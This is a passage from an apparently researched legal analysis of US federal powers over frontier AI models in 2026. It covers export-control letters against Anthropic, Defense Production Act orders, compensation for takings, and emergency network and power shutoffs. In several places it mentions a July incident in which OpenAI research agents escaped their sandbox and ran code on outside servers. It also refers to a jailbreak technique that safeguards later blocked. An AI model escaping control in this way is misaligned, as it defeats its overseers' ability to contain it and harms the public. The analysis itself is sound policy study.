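Commerce eased the order in two steps. In the first, on June 26, Lutnick allowed "certain trusted partners," their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign employees to use Mythos 5, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). Bove put the number of approved companies and federal agencies at more than 100. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards than Fable 5 but came back first, probably because officials could approve its users by name. Fable 5, which was meant for the general public, stayed offline.

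On June 30 Lutnick withdrew the controls on both models, and access returned the next day. By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier that blocked the Amazon technique in more than 99% of cases but also interrupted more harmless coding work. The company had also made promises that went well beyond fixing that flaw. According to The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return*, Lutnick said Anthropic would look for security risks and address them, help develop standards for future models, and report malicious activity to the government. Anthropic's own list of commitments included early government access to its most capable models, advance copies of its reports on hacking threats, and computing power for government research. Some of these commitments extended work it had been doing with federal testers for nearly two years.

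Neither legal provision Lutnick cited requires a developer to hand over a model for testing before release. The department got these commitments by bargaining while the company's newest product was offline. It kept some leverage afterward. In his June 26 letter, Lutnick reserved the right to change the license requirements, according to the Washington Examiner's *US releases Anthropic’s Mythos model to companies and agencies after block* (2026). Noqta (2026) reported that the controls could return if "circumstances change" or if Anthropic broke its commitments.

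### The legal basis for the letter

Congress passed the Export Control Reform Act in 2018 as a permanent law on exports of commercial goods, software and technology that also have military or intelligence uses. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security administers it through the Export Administration Regulations. Ordinarily the bureau publishes a list of controlled items, and exporters check whether they need a license to send an item to a particular country.

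An "is informed" letter is much faster. The bureau notifies one company that it needs a license, and the requirement binds that company at once without a public rule. Commerce has used such letters fairly regularly to restrict sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to particular Chinese customers, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive* (2026). Public restrictions often follow. Kessler told the House committee that the letters do not need sign-off from the State, Defense and Energy departments, which review ordinary license applications. Commerce can therefore act alone within a day, which makes this power attractive in an emergency.

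Lutnick's letter rested on two provisions. One is a Bureau of Industry and Security regulation, *§ 744.22 Restrictions on exports, reexports, and transfers (in-country)*. It allows an "is informed" letter when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will end up with the military intelligence services of China, Russia, Belarus, Burma, Cambodia, Venezuela, or embargoed countries such as Iran and North Korea.

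The rule on foreign military intelligence is an odd basis for banning access by every foreigner. Because the regulation covers the risk of "diversion" as well as direct use, Commerce could argue that a customer in France might pass access on to Russian military intelligence. That would justify a license requirement in many countries, but it would be harder to explain why a Canadian programmer or one of Anthropic's own foreign engineers posed an unacceptable risk. The law firm Mayer Brown thinks the models' reported hacking abilities gave some factual basis for worrying about foreign military intelligence, but it knows of no precedent for a worldwide requirement on these grounds.

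Anthropic was also unlikely to obtain licenses under the regulation. The bureau reviews applications with a "presumption of denial", which Anthropic would have had to overcome for each foreign customer or group of customers, so it made more sense to negotiate the withdrawal of the whole order.

The second provision, 50 U.S.C. 4817(b)(1), comes from the 2018 Act itself and covers emerging technologies that are essential to national security. Here Congress expressly approved individual letters. The text on FindLaw authorizes "interim controls", such as informing a person that an export needs a license. But these controls apply to technology that the government has identified through a process involving several agencies and public comment.

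In a June 18 letter, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026), two House Democrats and two House Republicans asked Lutnick whether his department had followed that process and, if not, what entitled it to skip it. This is a serious weakness in the government's case. "Interim" might mean that a control can come before the detailed rules, but the statute still seems to require officials to identify the technology first.

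Commerce also may not use section 4817 on anything that IEEPA's exceptions protect, including the informational materials covered by the Berman Amendment. Anthropic could therefore have raised the amendment against the half of the letter that rested on section 4817, but not against the half that rested on the military intelligence regulation. Critics of the order have partly missed this limit. *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, an essay on the Harvard Law Review's blog, says that IEEPA carries the amendment's protection and export controls do not.

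### Is using a model an export?

Even a well-reasoned letter would fail if nobody was exporting anything. The regulations define an export as sending an item out of the country, but a deemed-export rule extends the definition to some releases within the United States. Under that rule, releasing technology or source code to a foreigner in the United States, for example by letting a foreign engineer in San Francisco read controlled blueprints, counts as an export to that person's home country. The rule does not apply to lawful permanent residents.

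Neither definition was written with chatbots in mind. Whether either applies depends on what the government is trying to control, and Rozenshtein distinguishes three possibilities.

| What the government controls | What reaches a foreign user | Who loses access |
|---|---|---|
| The model weights | Nothing, because the weights stay on the company's servers | Foreign employees who work with the weights |
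| Particular outputs | The answer itself | Foreigners who seek controlled information |
| Any use of the running model | Whatever answers the user gets, dangerous or not | Every foreign user |

A model's weights fit most easily into export law, because giving them to a foreigner resembles handing over blueprints. The Biden administration put the weights of some advanced models on the control list in January 2025, and the Trump administration abandoned that rule in May. A control on weights would have left ordinary customers' access to Fable 5 intact, but it would have affected Anthropic's foreign researchers, some of whom the company might have needed to repair the flaw.

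The government could plausibly base export restrictions on a model's outputs. The regulations treat information needed to develop or use a controlled item as "technology", and they treat written exchanges of technology with a foreigner as a release. If Fable explained to a foreign user how to build a controlled hacking tool, its answer could meet both definitions. This would support a rule against giving foreigners certain kinds of answers. To justify cutting foreigners off entirely, Commerce would have to show that Anthropic's safeguards could not reliably stop those answers, which the two sides disputed. Lutnick did not make this argument in his letter, which, according to the Harvard essay, named the models but no controlled item that their outputs might help someone build.

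The order restricted access, and the main obstacle to that restriction is the bureau's own past statements. The Bureau of Industry and Security (2009) told a company in an opinion letter that renting out computing capacity was a service outside the regulations, because the provider sent the user no software or technology. The company therefore did not have to ask about its customers' nationality. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Advisory Opinion on Cloud-based Storefronts* (2014) applied the same reasoning to programs that customers use online without downloading them. Companies have relied on these opinions for years, and according to Mayer Brown they were still on the bureau's website in June 2026. The opinions are part of the reason Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality.

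The government has some room to argue that the old opinions don't apply to Fable. Each opinion covers only the facts the company described, and according to the 2009 letter, different facts could lead to different obligations. In the 2014 case, customers sent in their own data and got it back processed, while a customer who asks Fable a question may receive knowledge they never had. The bureau noted in 2014 that "there may be export of technology in this context", although no software had left the country. But this argument relies on the theory about outputs, and it would not make a foreigner's request for a recipe an export.

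The Harvard essay considers another argument that Commerce might make, that access to a model could amount to a release of the technology if enough access lets a rival reproduce it through distillation. In distillation, someone sends a model a huge number of questions and uses the answers to train a copy with similar abilities. Anthropic has complained that Chinese laboratories do this to its models.

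The essay's reply is based on how the regulations treat ordinary software. Programs have source code, which people can read, and object code, which computers run. With a lot of work, an expert can reconstruct something like the source code from the object code, yet the Bureau of Industry and Security's *§ 734.13 Export* (2016) expressly excludes object code from the deemed-export rule. A chat window reveals far less than object code does. The comparison is persuasive for ordinary users, who could not distill a model with a few hundred questions, but Commerce would have a better case against a customer it caught sending millions of questions.

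The U.S. Congress' *Remote Access Security Act* would remove much of the doubt by letting Commerce regulate a foreigner's use of a controlled item over a network when that use could pose a serious risk to national security or foreign policy. The House passed the bill on January 12, 2026 by 369 votes to 22, according to The Lobby's *Remote Access Security Act*. In August it was still in the Senate Banking Committee, according to PolicySoup's *Remote Access Security Act*. Rozenshtein and Mayer Brown both take the bill as a sign that the 2018 law does not cover remote access. That inference is reasonable but not conclusive, because lawmakers sometimes pass a bill to confirm a power that an agency already claims, and only one chamber has acted.

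The bill would also do little about secrecy. It requires Commerce to keep two congressional committees informed of planned regulations on remote access, but does not clearly apply that duty to a letter to one company.

Rozenshtein, writing before the letter became public, thought the government had at least a plausible legal framework. The Harvard essay, written afterward, calls the legal backing "novel and uncertain". The later assessment is more reliable because the letter made the government's position weaker than Rozenshtein had supposed. In it, the government chose the broadest of the three theories and tied it to a regulation about a few countries' military intelligence services.

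### The lawsuit that ended without a ruling

Legion LegalTech, a small company in San Jose, California, nearly got a judge to decide the question. It sells drafting and case-management software to lawyers and depended on Fable 5 to build and run that software. The company is American, but some of its developers are Canadians working from Canada. On June 23 it sued in federal court in Washington (*Legion LegalTech, Corp. v. United States*). It asked the judge to cancel the order and said it would seek an injunction to stop enforcement while the case was pending.

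Legion argued that Commerce had exceeded its authority under the Export Control Reform Act, and that the Berman Amendment protected Fable and its answers. It called the damage "immediate, irreparable, and existential", saying that a company in such a fast-moving industry cannot make up for lost weeks. Anthropic did not join the case and thanked the administration for working toward a quick solution.

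The controls ended a week later. Legion dropped the case after access returned, according to Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* (2026), a notice from the company's law firm. The government therefore never had to defend its theory before a judge and can use it again. Future orders may end the same way. Customers have the most reason to sue, but their case ends if the developer, which has the most reason to negotiate, reaches a deal with the government.

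### How far this power extends

Americans lost access to Fable 5 only because Anthropic could not check who its users were; Lutnick's letter did not forbid American citizens to use the model. A developer that sold only to American businesses with verified staff could have complied with the same letter and kept most of its customers. If AI companies start checking users' identities, partly to protect themselves from another such order, Commerce will lose its ability to take a model off the American market in this way.

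Published weights are also largely beyond this power because, as the Harvard essay notes, the regulations exempt software that is already widely available to the public. In the dangerous model case, the company would therefore have to receive the order before it released the weights. The order also wouldn't affect access to foreign models. While Fable 5 was offline, anyone could still use Kimi K2.7.

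"Is informed" letters suit the foreign attack case better. If Russian military intelligence were using an American model to plan attacks, a letter requiring the developer to cut off that user would fit both the military intelligence regulation and the bureau's usual practice of naming particular customers. The developer could still argue that online access is not an export. IEEPA sanctions would avoid that argument because they can cover services as well as goods.

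An export license requirement would be almost useless against a loss of control. The research model that escaped from OpenAI's sandbox in July had no foreign customers to cut off. A letter imposing the requirement would have applied mainly to OpenAI's foreign employees, and might have removed some of the engineers trying to stop the agents. As with IEEPA, the power would suit the situation better once agents had copied a model's weights overseas, but by then a license requirement could only help officials punish someone for the transfer.

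### When officials ask instead of ordering

Since June, the government has influenced new models mostly through requests. These began with the president's order of June 2, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), which told several agencies to create a voluntary arrangement by August 1 for testing the hacking abilities of frontier models. Latham & Watkins' *President Trump Signs Executive Order Establishing AI Cybersecurity and Frontier Model Framework* (2026) explains that developers could give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing a model to "trusted partners", whom they could choose together with officials. The partners would get the model early so they could strengthen critical systems such as banks and power grids.

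The order applies to "covered frontier models" but does not define them. Officials use a classified test to decide which models qualify, so a developer may have to ask the government whether the arrangement applies to it. The order also states that nothing in the section creating the arrangement authorizes mandatory licensing of new models. This stops officials from citing the order as a source of licensing power, but Commerce kept the powers it already had under other laws, and Lutnick used one of them ten days later.

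On June 26, while Fable 5 was still offline, OpenAI was ready to launch GPT-5.6. At the government's request, it gave the model only to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with officials. Sam Altman called this "bad news" and said the company had planned an open launch. On July 8, Axios reported that the administration had cleared OpenAI to release the model broadly, according to the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026).

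No public law required OpenAI to wait those 12 days. If it had gone ahead, Commerce would have needed to send it a letter like the one Anthropic received, and perhaps defend that letter in court. But OpenAI had just seen its main rival lose its best product overnight. Even when the government's legal authority is weak, a company may comply because it would have to go without its newest model while it proved its case.

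In early August the administration reportedly finished the full framework for testing but did not publish it. The Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, argues that the government now runs a de facto licensing system without authority from Congress, in which officials set the standards, choose who gets a model early and decide when the public may have it. It warns that because the rules are secret, a president could name his own party's national committee a trusted partner before an election and exclude the other party's. The center still wants Congress to let the executive restrict a model temporarily, with public disclosure and court review. Anthropic likewise says the government should be able to block unsafe releases through a fair process set by statute.

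The administration says the arrangement is voluntary, as the June order repeatedly states. Kessler told the House committee that he expected more rules on frontier releases, but he did not think more regulation "equates to more national security". When a Democratic congressman asked what would make the next developer come forward, Kessler replied that companies now knew the bureau had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models" if they did not follow the order's path. That remark is hard to reconcile with a purely voluntary system. In June, Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026) had more cautiously described the order as "voluntary in form".

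A true licensing law would make it illegal to release a model without approval, and nobody has shown that doing so is illegal today. A developer can probably still refuse an informal request if the government has no wish to punish it. In other ways, the present arrangement is worse for a company than a license. A licensing statute would normally set criteria and a deadline, and a company could challenge a refusal in court. A company that gives in to an informal request has no decision to appeal, and the public may never learn the reason for the delay.

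The reviews also have a large gap, because deciding who should be allowed to use a finished product does not prevent accidents in a company's own testing. OpenAI's test agents began their escape on July 8, the same day Axios reported that officials had approved GPT-5.6, one of the models involved.

By December officials were also making requests about research. The New York Times reported that the National Security Agency had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause their work on cryptography, according to Digg's *NSA asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause cryptography research, NYT reports* (2026). The companies had told the government that their models had found weaknesses in cryptography, the mathematics that keeps bank transfers and private messages secret. The agency, which breaks foreign codes and protects sensitive government systems, also wanted any further work limited to a small team that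 coordinated with it.

The companies replied publicly on December 5 in their *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography* (2026). They announced no pause, and said that the weaknesses posed no immediate threat to the public, that they had restricted access to the findings, and that they were adding safeguards to keep their models from helping people develop new attacks. In *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography, not less* (2026), the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser supports careful disclosure but opposes slowing the research, arguing that nobody can assume discoveries will stay inside one country or a few laboratories. If she is right, a pause would delay the people repairing the weaknesses while others kept looking for them.

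The companies' answer suggests that a government request is less persuasive when the legal power behind it is poorly suited to enforcing it. The Commerce Department already controls exports of some encryption products, so it could probably require a license before the companies shared unpublished findings with foreign colleagues. But export law would not let it stop an American researcher from continuing the work in an American office.

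## Can the government take control of a company's models or computers?

The federal government can put its own orders ahead of those from a company's other customers, and it can probably redirect some computing power to defense work. It has much less authority to take a model or a data center away from its owner. Congress ended the Defense Production Act's requisition power in 1953, and the Constitution requires the government to pay for private property it takes.

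### How the Defense Production Act works

Congress passed *The Defense Production Act of 1950* in the first months of the Korean War so that factories would fill military orders first. A president who judges that an order would promote "the national defense" can use the act without declaring an emergency. Congress has since widened that term to cover homeland security and the protection of critical infrastructure, including computer systems. Protecting the power grid from an AI attack would count, whether or not foreigners were behind the attack.

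Title I contains the Act's two compulsory powers. Under the first, an agency attaches a priority rating to a contract, and the supplier must fill that contract before its unrated work. The federal procurement rules on *Priorities and Allocations* set two ratings, DO and DX, with DX orders taking precedence. The government can also make a company accept an order it can fill. The Commerce Department runs the system under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Defense Priorities and Allocations System*. A company may have to answer an emergency preparedness order within six hours.

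The second power is broader and vaguer. The president may decide who gets materials, services and facilities, and may attach whatever "conditions" seem necessary for national defense. Officials used this power during the Korean War to ration metals such as aluminum and copper between military and civilian producers. *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can't Do to Anthropic* (Rozenshtein, 2026) cites James Baker, a former chief judge of the military's highest appeals court, who found that presidents have barely used the power since. Judges have therefore had few chances to define its limits.

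Anyone who willfully disobeys a Title I order faces up to a year in prison or a $10,000 fine. The fine is too small to matter much to a leading AI company, but its executives would take the prison term seriously. The government can also ask a judge for an injunction. The Act also makes it safer to comply, because a company that breaks a customer's contract to follow an order owes no damages, even if a court later finds the order invalid.

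Section 705 lets officials demand information through subpoenas, inspections of premises and sworn testimony, either to administer the Act or to study whether industry can support the national defense. They must first define the scope of the inquiry and confirm that no other agency already has adequate data. This power could have been useful in July, when no federal law required OpenAI to report its escaped agents. If officials had known there was something to ask about, a subpoena for the company's logs would have been defensible as part of a study of whether AI developers can protect the systems that national defense relies on.

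Section 708 covers voluntary agreements, which no company has to join. Competitors that jointly decide to hold back a product normally risk an antitrust suit. This section gives them a defense if the president initiates the agreement, the attorney general finds that nothing less harmful to competition would achieve its purpose, and officials supervise it. Frontier developers could use it to agree on a pause in one kind of training, or to share details of accounts that attackers were using. Officials must usually consult the antitrust agencies ten days before approaching companies and give seven days' public notice of a meeting. The president can personally waive the ten-day consultation after an event that degrades or destroys critical infrastructure. The Jerusalem Post's *Donald Trump invokes defense production act, citing limited capacity, supply chains* reported that on June 11, 2026,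 Trump made the finding that opens this process for munitions.

### Is the Act in force?

The Act was in force on December 5, 2026, and was due to expire on December 11. A stopgap funding bill had extended it from its earlier expiry date of September 30 (Congressional Record, 2026). The bill passed the Senate 90 to 6 and the House 370 to 48, according to GovCon Wire's *New CR Blocks New Defense Production Starts* (2026), and became law in early September.

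Congress has missed such deadlines before. Most of the Act lapsed from October 1990 to August 1991, a period that included the fighting in the Gulf War, and again in October and November 2025, according to Taxpayers for Common Sense.

The Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* (2026) lists a few sections of the Act that never expire, including the one on voluntary agreements and the one that shields companies from damages. If Congress did nothing by December 11, a president could still bring AI developers together the next day but could not give them priority orders. It is less clear whether the government could still demand information. Section 705 grants that power for two years after the Act ends, but the expiry clause does not list the section among its exceptions, which would give a company that wanted to withhold information a reason to litigate.

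In April 2026 a House committee voted 41 to 0 for a bill that would extend the Act to 2031 but allow Title I orders only during a declared national emergency, a declared disaster or a public health emergency. The Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026) suggests that this could restrict presidents. For AI the restriction would be mild, because a president can quickly declare a national emergency over a purely domestic threat.

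### The 2023 reporting rule

President Biden was the first to apply the Act to AI models. His executive order of October 30, 2023 relied on section 705 to require companies to report on their largest training runs, at first those using more than 10^26 computing operations. They had to describe how they protected the model weights and what they had learned from red-teaming, in which testers try to make a model do harm. Owners of very large computing clusters also had to report them. The order did not require companies to get approval before releasing a model.

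Critics thought Biden had used the Defense Production Act, a law for securing supplies, to regulate AI. In *Executive Orders on AI*, a brief for the free-market Mercatus Center, Mehra (2025) argued that presidents had traditionally used the Act to obtain tangible goods in a crisis. Biden wanted disclosures about dangers that had not yet appeared, and his order mentioned discrimination and lost jobs, which have little to do with defense. The National Taxpayers Union's *Recent Defense Production Act Use on AI & Drug Manufacturing* warned of a "backdoor licensing regime" and doubted that AI could yet pose the hacking and weapons risks the order cited.

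The rule can be defended on the text of Section 705, which expressly covers studies of what American industry can do for national defense and does not require a shortage. Mehra accepts that national defense includes protecting critical computer systems, and officials can hardly plan for that without knowing what the most capable models can do. The reporting rule itself covered training, security and test results, while the order's passages on discrimination and jobs served its wider aims. The doubt about hacking is also weaker after what OpenAI's agents did in July 2026. The critics' best remaining point is that a continuing duty to report every large training run looks more like supervision than a study.

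No court settled the matter. The Commerce Department proposed a regulation in September 2024 that would have made the reports quarterly, but never finished it, and Trump revoked Biden's order on January 20, 2025.

### The threat against Anthropic

Thirteen months later, the Trump administration threatened to use the Act far more forcefully. On February 24, 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and gave him until that Friday to accept the Pentagon's terms. Anthropic's contract with the Pentagon barred the military from using its Claude models for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance, but in January Hegseth had ordered that, within 180 days, all the department's AI contracts allow "any lawful use."

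Rozenshtein thinks that Hegseth probably had Title I in mind, and that its reach depends on what exactly the government demands.

| Demand | The government's argument | The company's reply |
|---|---|---|
| Serve the Pentagon before other customers | This is the everyday use of priority orders | Very little |
| Supply Claude without the contractual limits | It is the same model on different terms, and the president may set conditions when allocating services | The limits are part of the service, and nobody can buy Claude without them |
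| Retrain Claude to remove its safeguards | The Act covers services for developing critical technology | This is a new product, and making it could force the company to express values it rejects |

The second and third demands both raise the question of whether the Act can make a company supply something it does not sell. Some agencies, including the Department of Homeland Security, have assumed that it can. Baker replies that Congress should have stated such a power clearly, and did not. The Commerce Department's regulations let a company reject a priority order for a product or service it does not supply, unless the department directs otherwise.

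On the contractual limits, Rozenshtein thinks the government has the slightly stronger argument because the allocation power is broadly worded. Forcing a company to retrain its model would be much harder to defend. He compares it to the FBI's attempts in 2015 and 2016 to make Apple write software that would unlock iPhones. A federal magistrate judge in New York refused one of those requests. The comparison is imperfect because the FBI was relying on a weaker law, but it suggests that judges dislike forcing a company to build something that defeats its own product.

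The deadline passed without a public order under the Act. Anthropic kept its limits, and the Pentagon labeled the company a supply-chain risk instead. Rozenshtein had already pointed out that the two threats were hard to reconcile, since the supply-chain label implied that Anthropic's technology endangered the military, while an order under the Act implied that the military needed it.

### Can a production law stop a model?

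A priority order makes a company do more work for the government, so it is of little use when officials want a company to do less. During the July incident, for example, the need was to stop OpenAI's research model.

The Act could still help the people responding, although this help would not restrain the system causing the damage. In the foreign attack case, Commerce could give hospitals and power companies priority access to security engineers, replacement servers and cloud capacity. It could do the same for the victims of a loss of control.

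The best argument for a stop order relies on the allocation power. Computing capacity is a service, a data center is a facility, and protecting critical infrastructure counts as national defense, so the president could reserve the country's AI chips for approved work and allocate none to a dangerous model. Commerce's regulations provide for directives requiring a company to stop making an item or to switch a facility from one use to another. There is a loose precedent from 1942, when the War Production Board closed gold mines it considered nonessential, hoping the miners would move to copper and other metals needed for the war. The board acted under wartime priority laws that served as models for the 1950 Act.

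But the board closed the mines to free up scarce labor, while an order that left a company's chips idle would free up nothing that anyone needed. The regulations allow allocation only when priority orders cannot meet defense needs or would severely disrupt normal supply, and they call for spreading the burden fairly among suppliers. An order aimed at one developer would be hard to reconcile with either rule. The developer would also argue that the major questions doctrine weighs against reading a shutdown power into a law about production.

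The argument is stronger if the shortage is real. Suppose an attack exposes flaws in thousands of hospital systems, and defenders need a huge amount of computing power to find and repair them. The Commerce Department could divert chips to the defenders from a worrying training run, which would stop as a side effect. A judge would probably accept that, at least for a few weeks, but would probably reject an order that merely shut down the run and called it allocation.

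Even a valid order would reach only machines that officials could identify. In July some of the agents' code was running on Hugging Face's servers, so diverting OpenAI's chips might not have removed it. In the dangerous model case, an allocation order to the big cloud companies could make a model with published weights harder to run at large scale, but people could still run copies on their own computers.

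Officials who wanted to secure a model rather than stop it might attach conditions, for example by allocating chips only to developers that protect their weights against theft. They could cite the word "conditions" in the statute in support. They would still have to explain how the condition helped distribute scarce computing power, and a general security code for AI companies would look like ordinary regulation that Congress has not authorized.

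### When must the government pay?

From 1950 to 1953, Title II of the Act let the president requisition property for defense. Truman bypassed it and other laws when he seized the steel mills; his lawyers called its procedures too slow for the crisis. A narrower power remains in the Military Selective Service Act. If a company refuses a mandatory order for goods that Congress has authorized exclusively for the armed forces, the president can take over its plant. That power might cover a maker of military drones, but it would be hard to apply to the developer of a general-purpose chatbot.

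Whatever statute officials use, the Fifth Amendment requires "just compensation" when the government takes private property for public use. Physical control usually counts as a taking, even when temporary. In *United States v. Pewee Coal Co.* (1951), the Supreme Court made the government pay for losses it had caused while running a coal mine seized to prevent a strike.

The government may not have to compensate a company that it only orders to stop operating. The owners of the closed gold mines also sued, but they lost in *United States v. Central Eureka Mining Co.* (1958) because the government had never occupied or used the mines. Later cases allow compensation for some severe regulations, but a brief shutdown for safety would rarely qualify. Congress has made it fairly easy to put a company's computers to work for the government, for which the Constitution requires payment, but has provided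 no clear power to switch them off, which might cost the government nothing.

The government might also avoid paying for some property it destroys. In 1952 the Court denied compensation to oil companies whose Manila depots the Army had blown up to keep advancing Japanese troops from using them. Officials who wiped a server to stop a spreading AI system could cite that case, although a judge might well limit it to the battlefield.

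Model weights raise a harder problem, because the owner still has them after the government makes a copy. They are valuable largely because competitors do not have them. The closest precedent is *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto Co.* (1984), about secret data that a pesticide maker had submitted to a federal agency. The Court held that trade secrets are property, and that it could be a taking for the government to use or disclose them after promising confidentiality. It found no taking where the law had warned the company in advance that disclosure was possible.

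If federal testers stored a copy of the weights securely, the developer would suffer little measurable harm, so its claim for compensation would be weak. The claim would be much stronger if officials gave the weights to a rival, or ran the model themselves to avoid paying for it. Section 705 might even help the developer, since it contains a promise to keep sensitive information confidential. But the president may disclose that information when secrecy would harm national defense, and the government would argue that this exception gave the developer notice of possible disclosure.

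### An example: thirty days in a commandeered cluster

Suppose a cloud company in Ohio rents out a cluster of 10,000 AI chips. Long-term customers pay $2 per chip per hour, and the market rate for a short rental is $3. After an attack on hospitals, the government wants the whole cluster for 30 days to search medical software for flaws.

The simplest route is a DX-rated order. The company already rents out computing power, so it cannot object that the government wants a product it does not sell. It may not charge the government more than it would charge a comparable customer. Thirty days come to 7.2 million chip-hours, which cost $21.6 million at the short-term rate. The government pays this under a contract, so no constitutional question has to be settled.

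The Defense Production Act gives officials no power to take over the building instead of issuing an order. If they did so anyway, the company could ask a judge to put it back in control, or sue for money in the Court of Federal Claims, which would probably take years. In *United States v. General Motors Corp.* (1945), a case about a warehouse that the Army had taken over, the Supreme Court based compensation on what a short-term occupant would pay and allowed for the owner's cost of moving out. The Ohio company could therefore claim about $21.6 million at the $3 rate, instead of the $14.4 million that its long-term customers would have paid. If moving their work elsewhere cost another $1 million, the claim would be about $22.6 million, plus interest.

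The cloud company's customers would fare worse. Suppose one, a developer, loses $50 million because its new model is a month late. In *Omnia Commercial Co. v. United States* (1923), the government requisitioned a steel company's output, and a buyer with a valuable contract for some of that steel received no compensation because the government had taken the steel and not the contract. Under the DX order, the developer could not recover damages from the cloud company either.

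If the developer owned the cluster, compensation would still depend mainly on what the chips would rent for. Falling a month behind its competitors could cost the developer many times more, but the government would probably not have to pay for that loss.

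## Can the government cut off networks, electricity or data centers?

Federal officials have strong powers over communications and electricity, but none clearly lets them disconnect a data center because a dangerous model is running there. The president can close wire networks only during a war or the threat of one. The energy secretary can issue emergency orders only in response to a shortage of electricity or a danger to the power grid.

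### Section 706 and the internet

Section 706 of the Communications Act of 1934 is the closest American law to an internet kill switch. It gives the president separate powers over radio and wire communications, with different triggers. The president can use the radio power after proclaiming a war, a threat of war, a "state of public peril or disaster" or another national emergency, or in order to keep the country neutral. For the wire power, the U.S. Code requires a proclamation of "a state or threat of war involving the United States". A runaway model in an American laboratory could well be a public peril but would be hard to call a threat of war.

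Under either power, the president can suspend or amend the rules of the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), close a station or facility and remove its equipment, or let a federal department use or control it. The wire power expires no later than six months after the war or threat ends. The law requires "just compensation" for owners when the government uses or controls a facility, but not when it closes one. A company that willfully disobeys can be fined up to $5,000, and its executives could spend a year in prison. Once the president has made the necessary proclamation, an executive order lets the director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy exercise these powers. Officials briefed the current director, Michael Kratsios, on the July incident.

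"Control" can mean much less than a takeover. In an early opinion on radio stations, the Department of Justice concluded that the president could block particular messages that threatened national security while leaving the stations with their owners. The wire provision also uses the word "control," so a president might be able to make a carrier stop traffic to and from one building without shutting down a whole region. The department also pointed to a separate ban on intercepting messages and disclosing their contents. A ban like that could matter if officials had to inspect traffic to identify a model's messages.

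These powers originated in wartime. In 1918 Congress let President Woodrow Wilson take over the country's telephone and telegraph systems, which the Post Office then ran for a year. That authority later lapsed, according to a congressional report on the bill that added the wire power to section 706. The bill became law in January 1942, seven weeks after the attack on Pearl Harbor. In 1951 Congress extended the radio power to devices that an enemy could use for navigation.

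No court has decided whether the wire power covers the internet. The government's best argument is the original law's definition of wire communication, printed in the FCC's *Communications Act 1934* (1934), which covers signals "of all kinds" sent by "wire, cable, or other like connection", along with facilities and services "incidental to such transmission". Fiber-optic cable easily fits that description. Senators Joseph Lieberman and Susan Collins relied on this broad reading in 2010, when critics said their cybersecurity bill, which Congress never passed, would create an internet kill switch. Their side replied that section 706 already let a president shut down a network, and that the bill would provide a narrower tool.

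Opponents of the broad reading can answer that Congress in 1942 was thinking of telephones and telegraphs, and that shutting down the internet would silence millions of people who had done nothing wrong. They could also cite the three justices in the 2026 tariff case who wanted clear authorization for such important powers. On the text alone, the government probably has the better argument about an internet provider's cables and switching equipment.

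During a war scare, a president would have a plausible legal basis for closing the lines into a data center but a poor one for closing a cloud provider's servers inside it. A telephone exchange exists to pass messages along, while a server running a model mostly computes. The president could invoke the radio power more easily and use it to shut cell towers and satellite links, but that would not solve the problem because large data centers mainly use fiber.

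### Emergency orders over electricity

Two sections of the Federal Power Act let the energy secretary give emergency orders.

| | Section 202(c) | Section 215A |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | A war, or an emergency in the electricity supply | An actual or imminent cyberattack, physical attack, electromagnetic pulse or solar storm that seriously affects the grid |
| Who decides | The energy secretary | The president identifies the emergency in writing, and the energy secretary then issues orders |
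| Who can receive an order | Mainly power producers, utilities and grid operators; recent orders also cover data centers' generators | The bodies that oversee grid reliability, and any owner, user or operator of critical grid infrastructure |
| Duration | Temporary; at most 90 days at a time if the order may conflict with environmental law | At most 15 days at a time, with a new presidential finding for each renewal |
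| Could it cut power to one data center? | Perhaps, during a real shortage | Probably, if the cut would protect the grid |

The Congressional Research Service once described section 202(c) as letting the Department of Energy order almost any temporary change to the electricity system. The D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, narrowed that power on September 11, 2026, in *People of the State of Michigan v. United States Department of Energy*. The department had ordered an old coal plant in Michigan to stay open after state regulators and the regional grid operator approved its closure. The three judges unanimously ruled against the department. They held that officials must identify a risk of substantial harm from inadequate electricity supply, and that the risk must call for immediate action by the department rather than by the states.

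That ruling would make it very hard to use section 202(c) against an AI model. The judges treated the section as a last resort for maintaining the supply of electricity, which a dangerous model does not reduce. A government lawyer might still stretch the section's list of emergency causes, which ends with "or other causes", to include an AI system.

The Department of Energy has already used this section to change how data centers get their power. On May 18, 2026, during unusually hot weather, its *Order No. 202-26-23* (2026) allowed PJM, which runs the grid in all or part of 13 states and Washington, D.C., to require data centers to run their backup generators as a last resort before it cut off other customers. The order exempted generators serving hospitals, emergency call centers and similar facilities, and it expired after three days. Energy Secretary Chris Wright had issued comparable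 orders during a January cold spell. Wittenberg (2026) called that approach novel in *Wright uses deep freeze to unleash data center generators*.

These orders took demand off the grid but left the data centers running, which shows why cutting the power might not stop a model. Large centers often store enough diesel to run backup generators for a day or more, so officials would have to shut those off too. Abruptly disconnecting a very large data center could also threaten the grid. In July 2024, about 60 data centers in Northern Virginia switched to backup power at almost the same time after a fault on a transmission line, and the sudden loss of about 1,500 megawatts of demand alarmed grid operators.

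Section 215A, which Congress added in 2015, fits a cyberattack better and does not require a foreign attacker. If AI agents in a data center were breaking into the control systems of power plants, the president could identify a grid security emergency, and the secretary could order the local utility to disconnect the building. A data center that draws power directly from high-voltage lines might also count as a "user" of critical infrastructure. The secretary could then send the order to its owner and have it cover the data center's generators.

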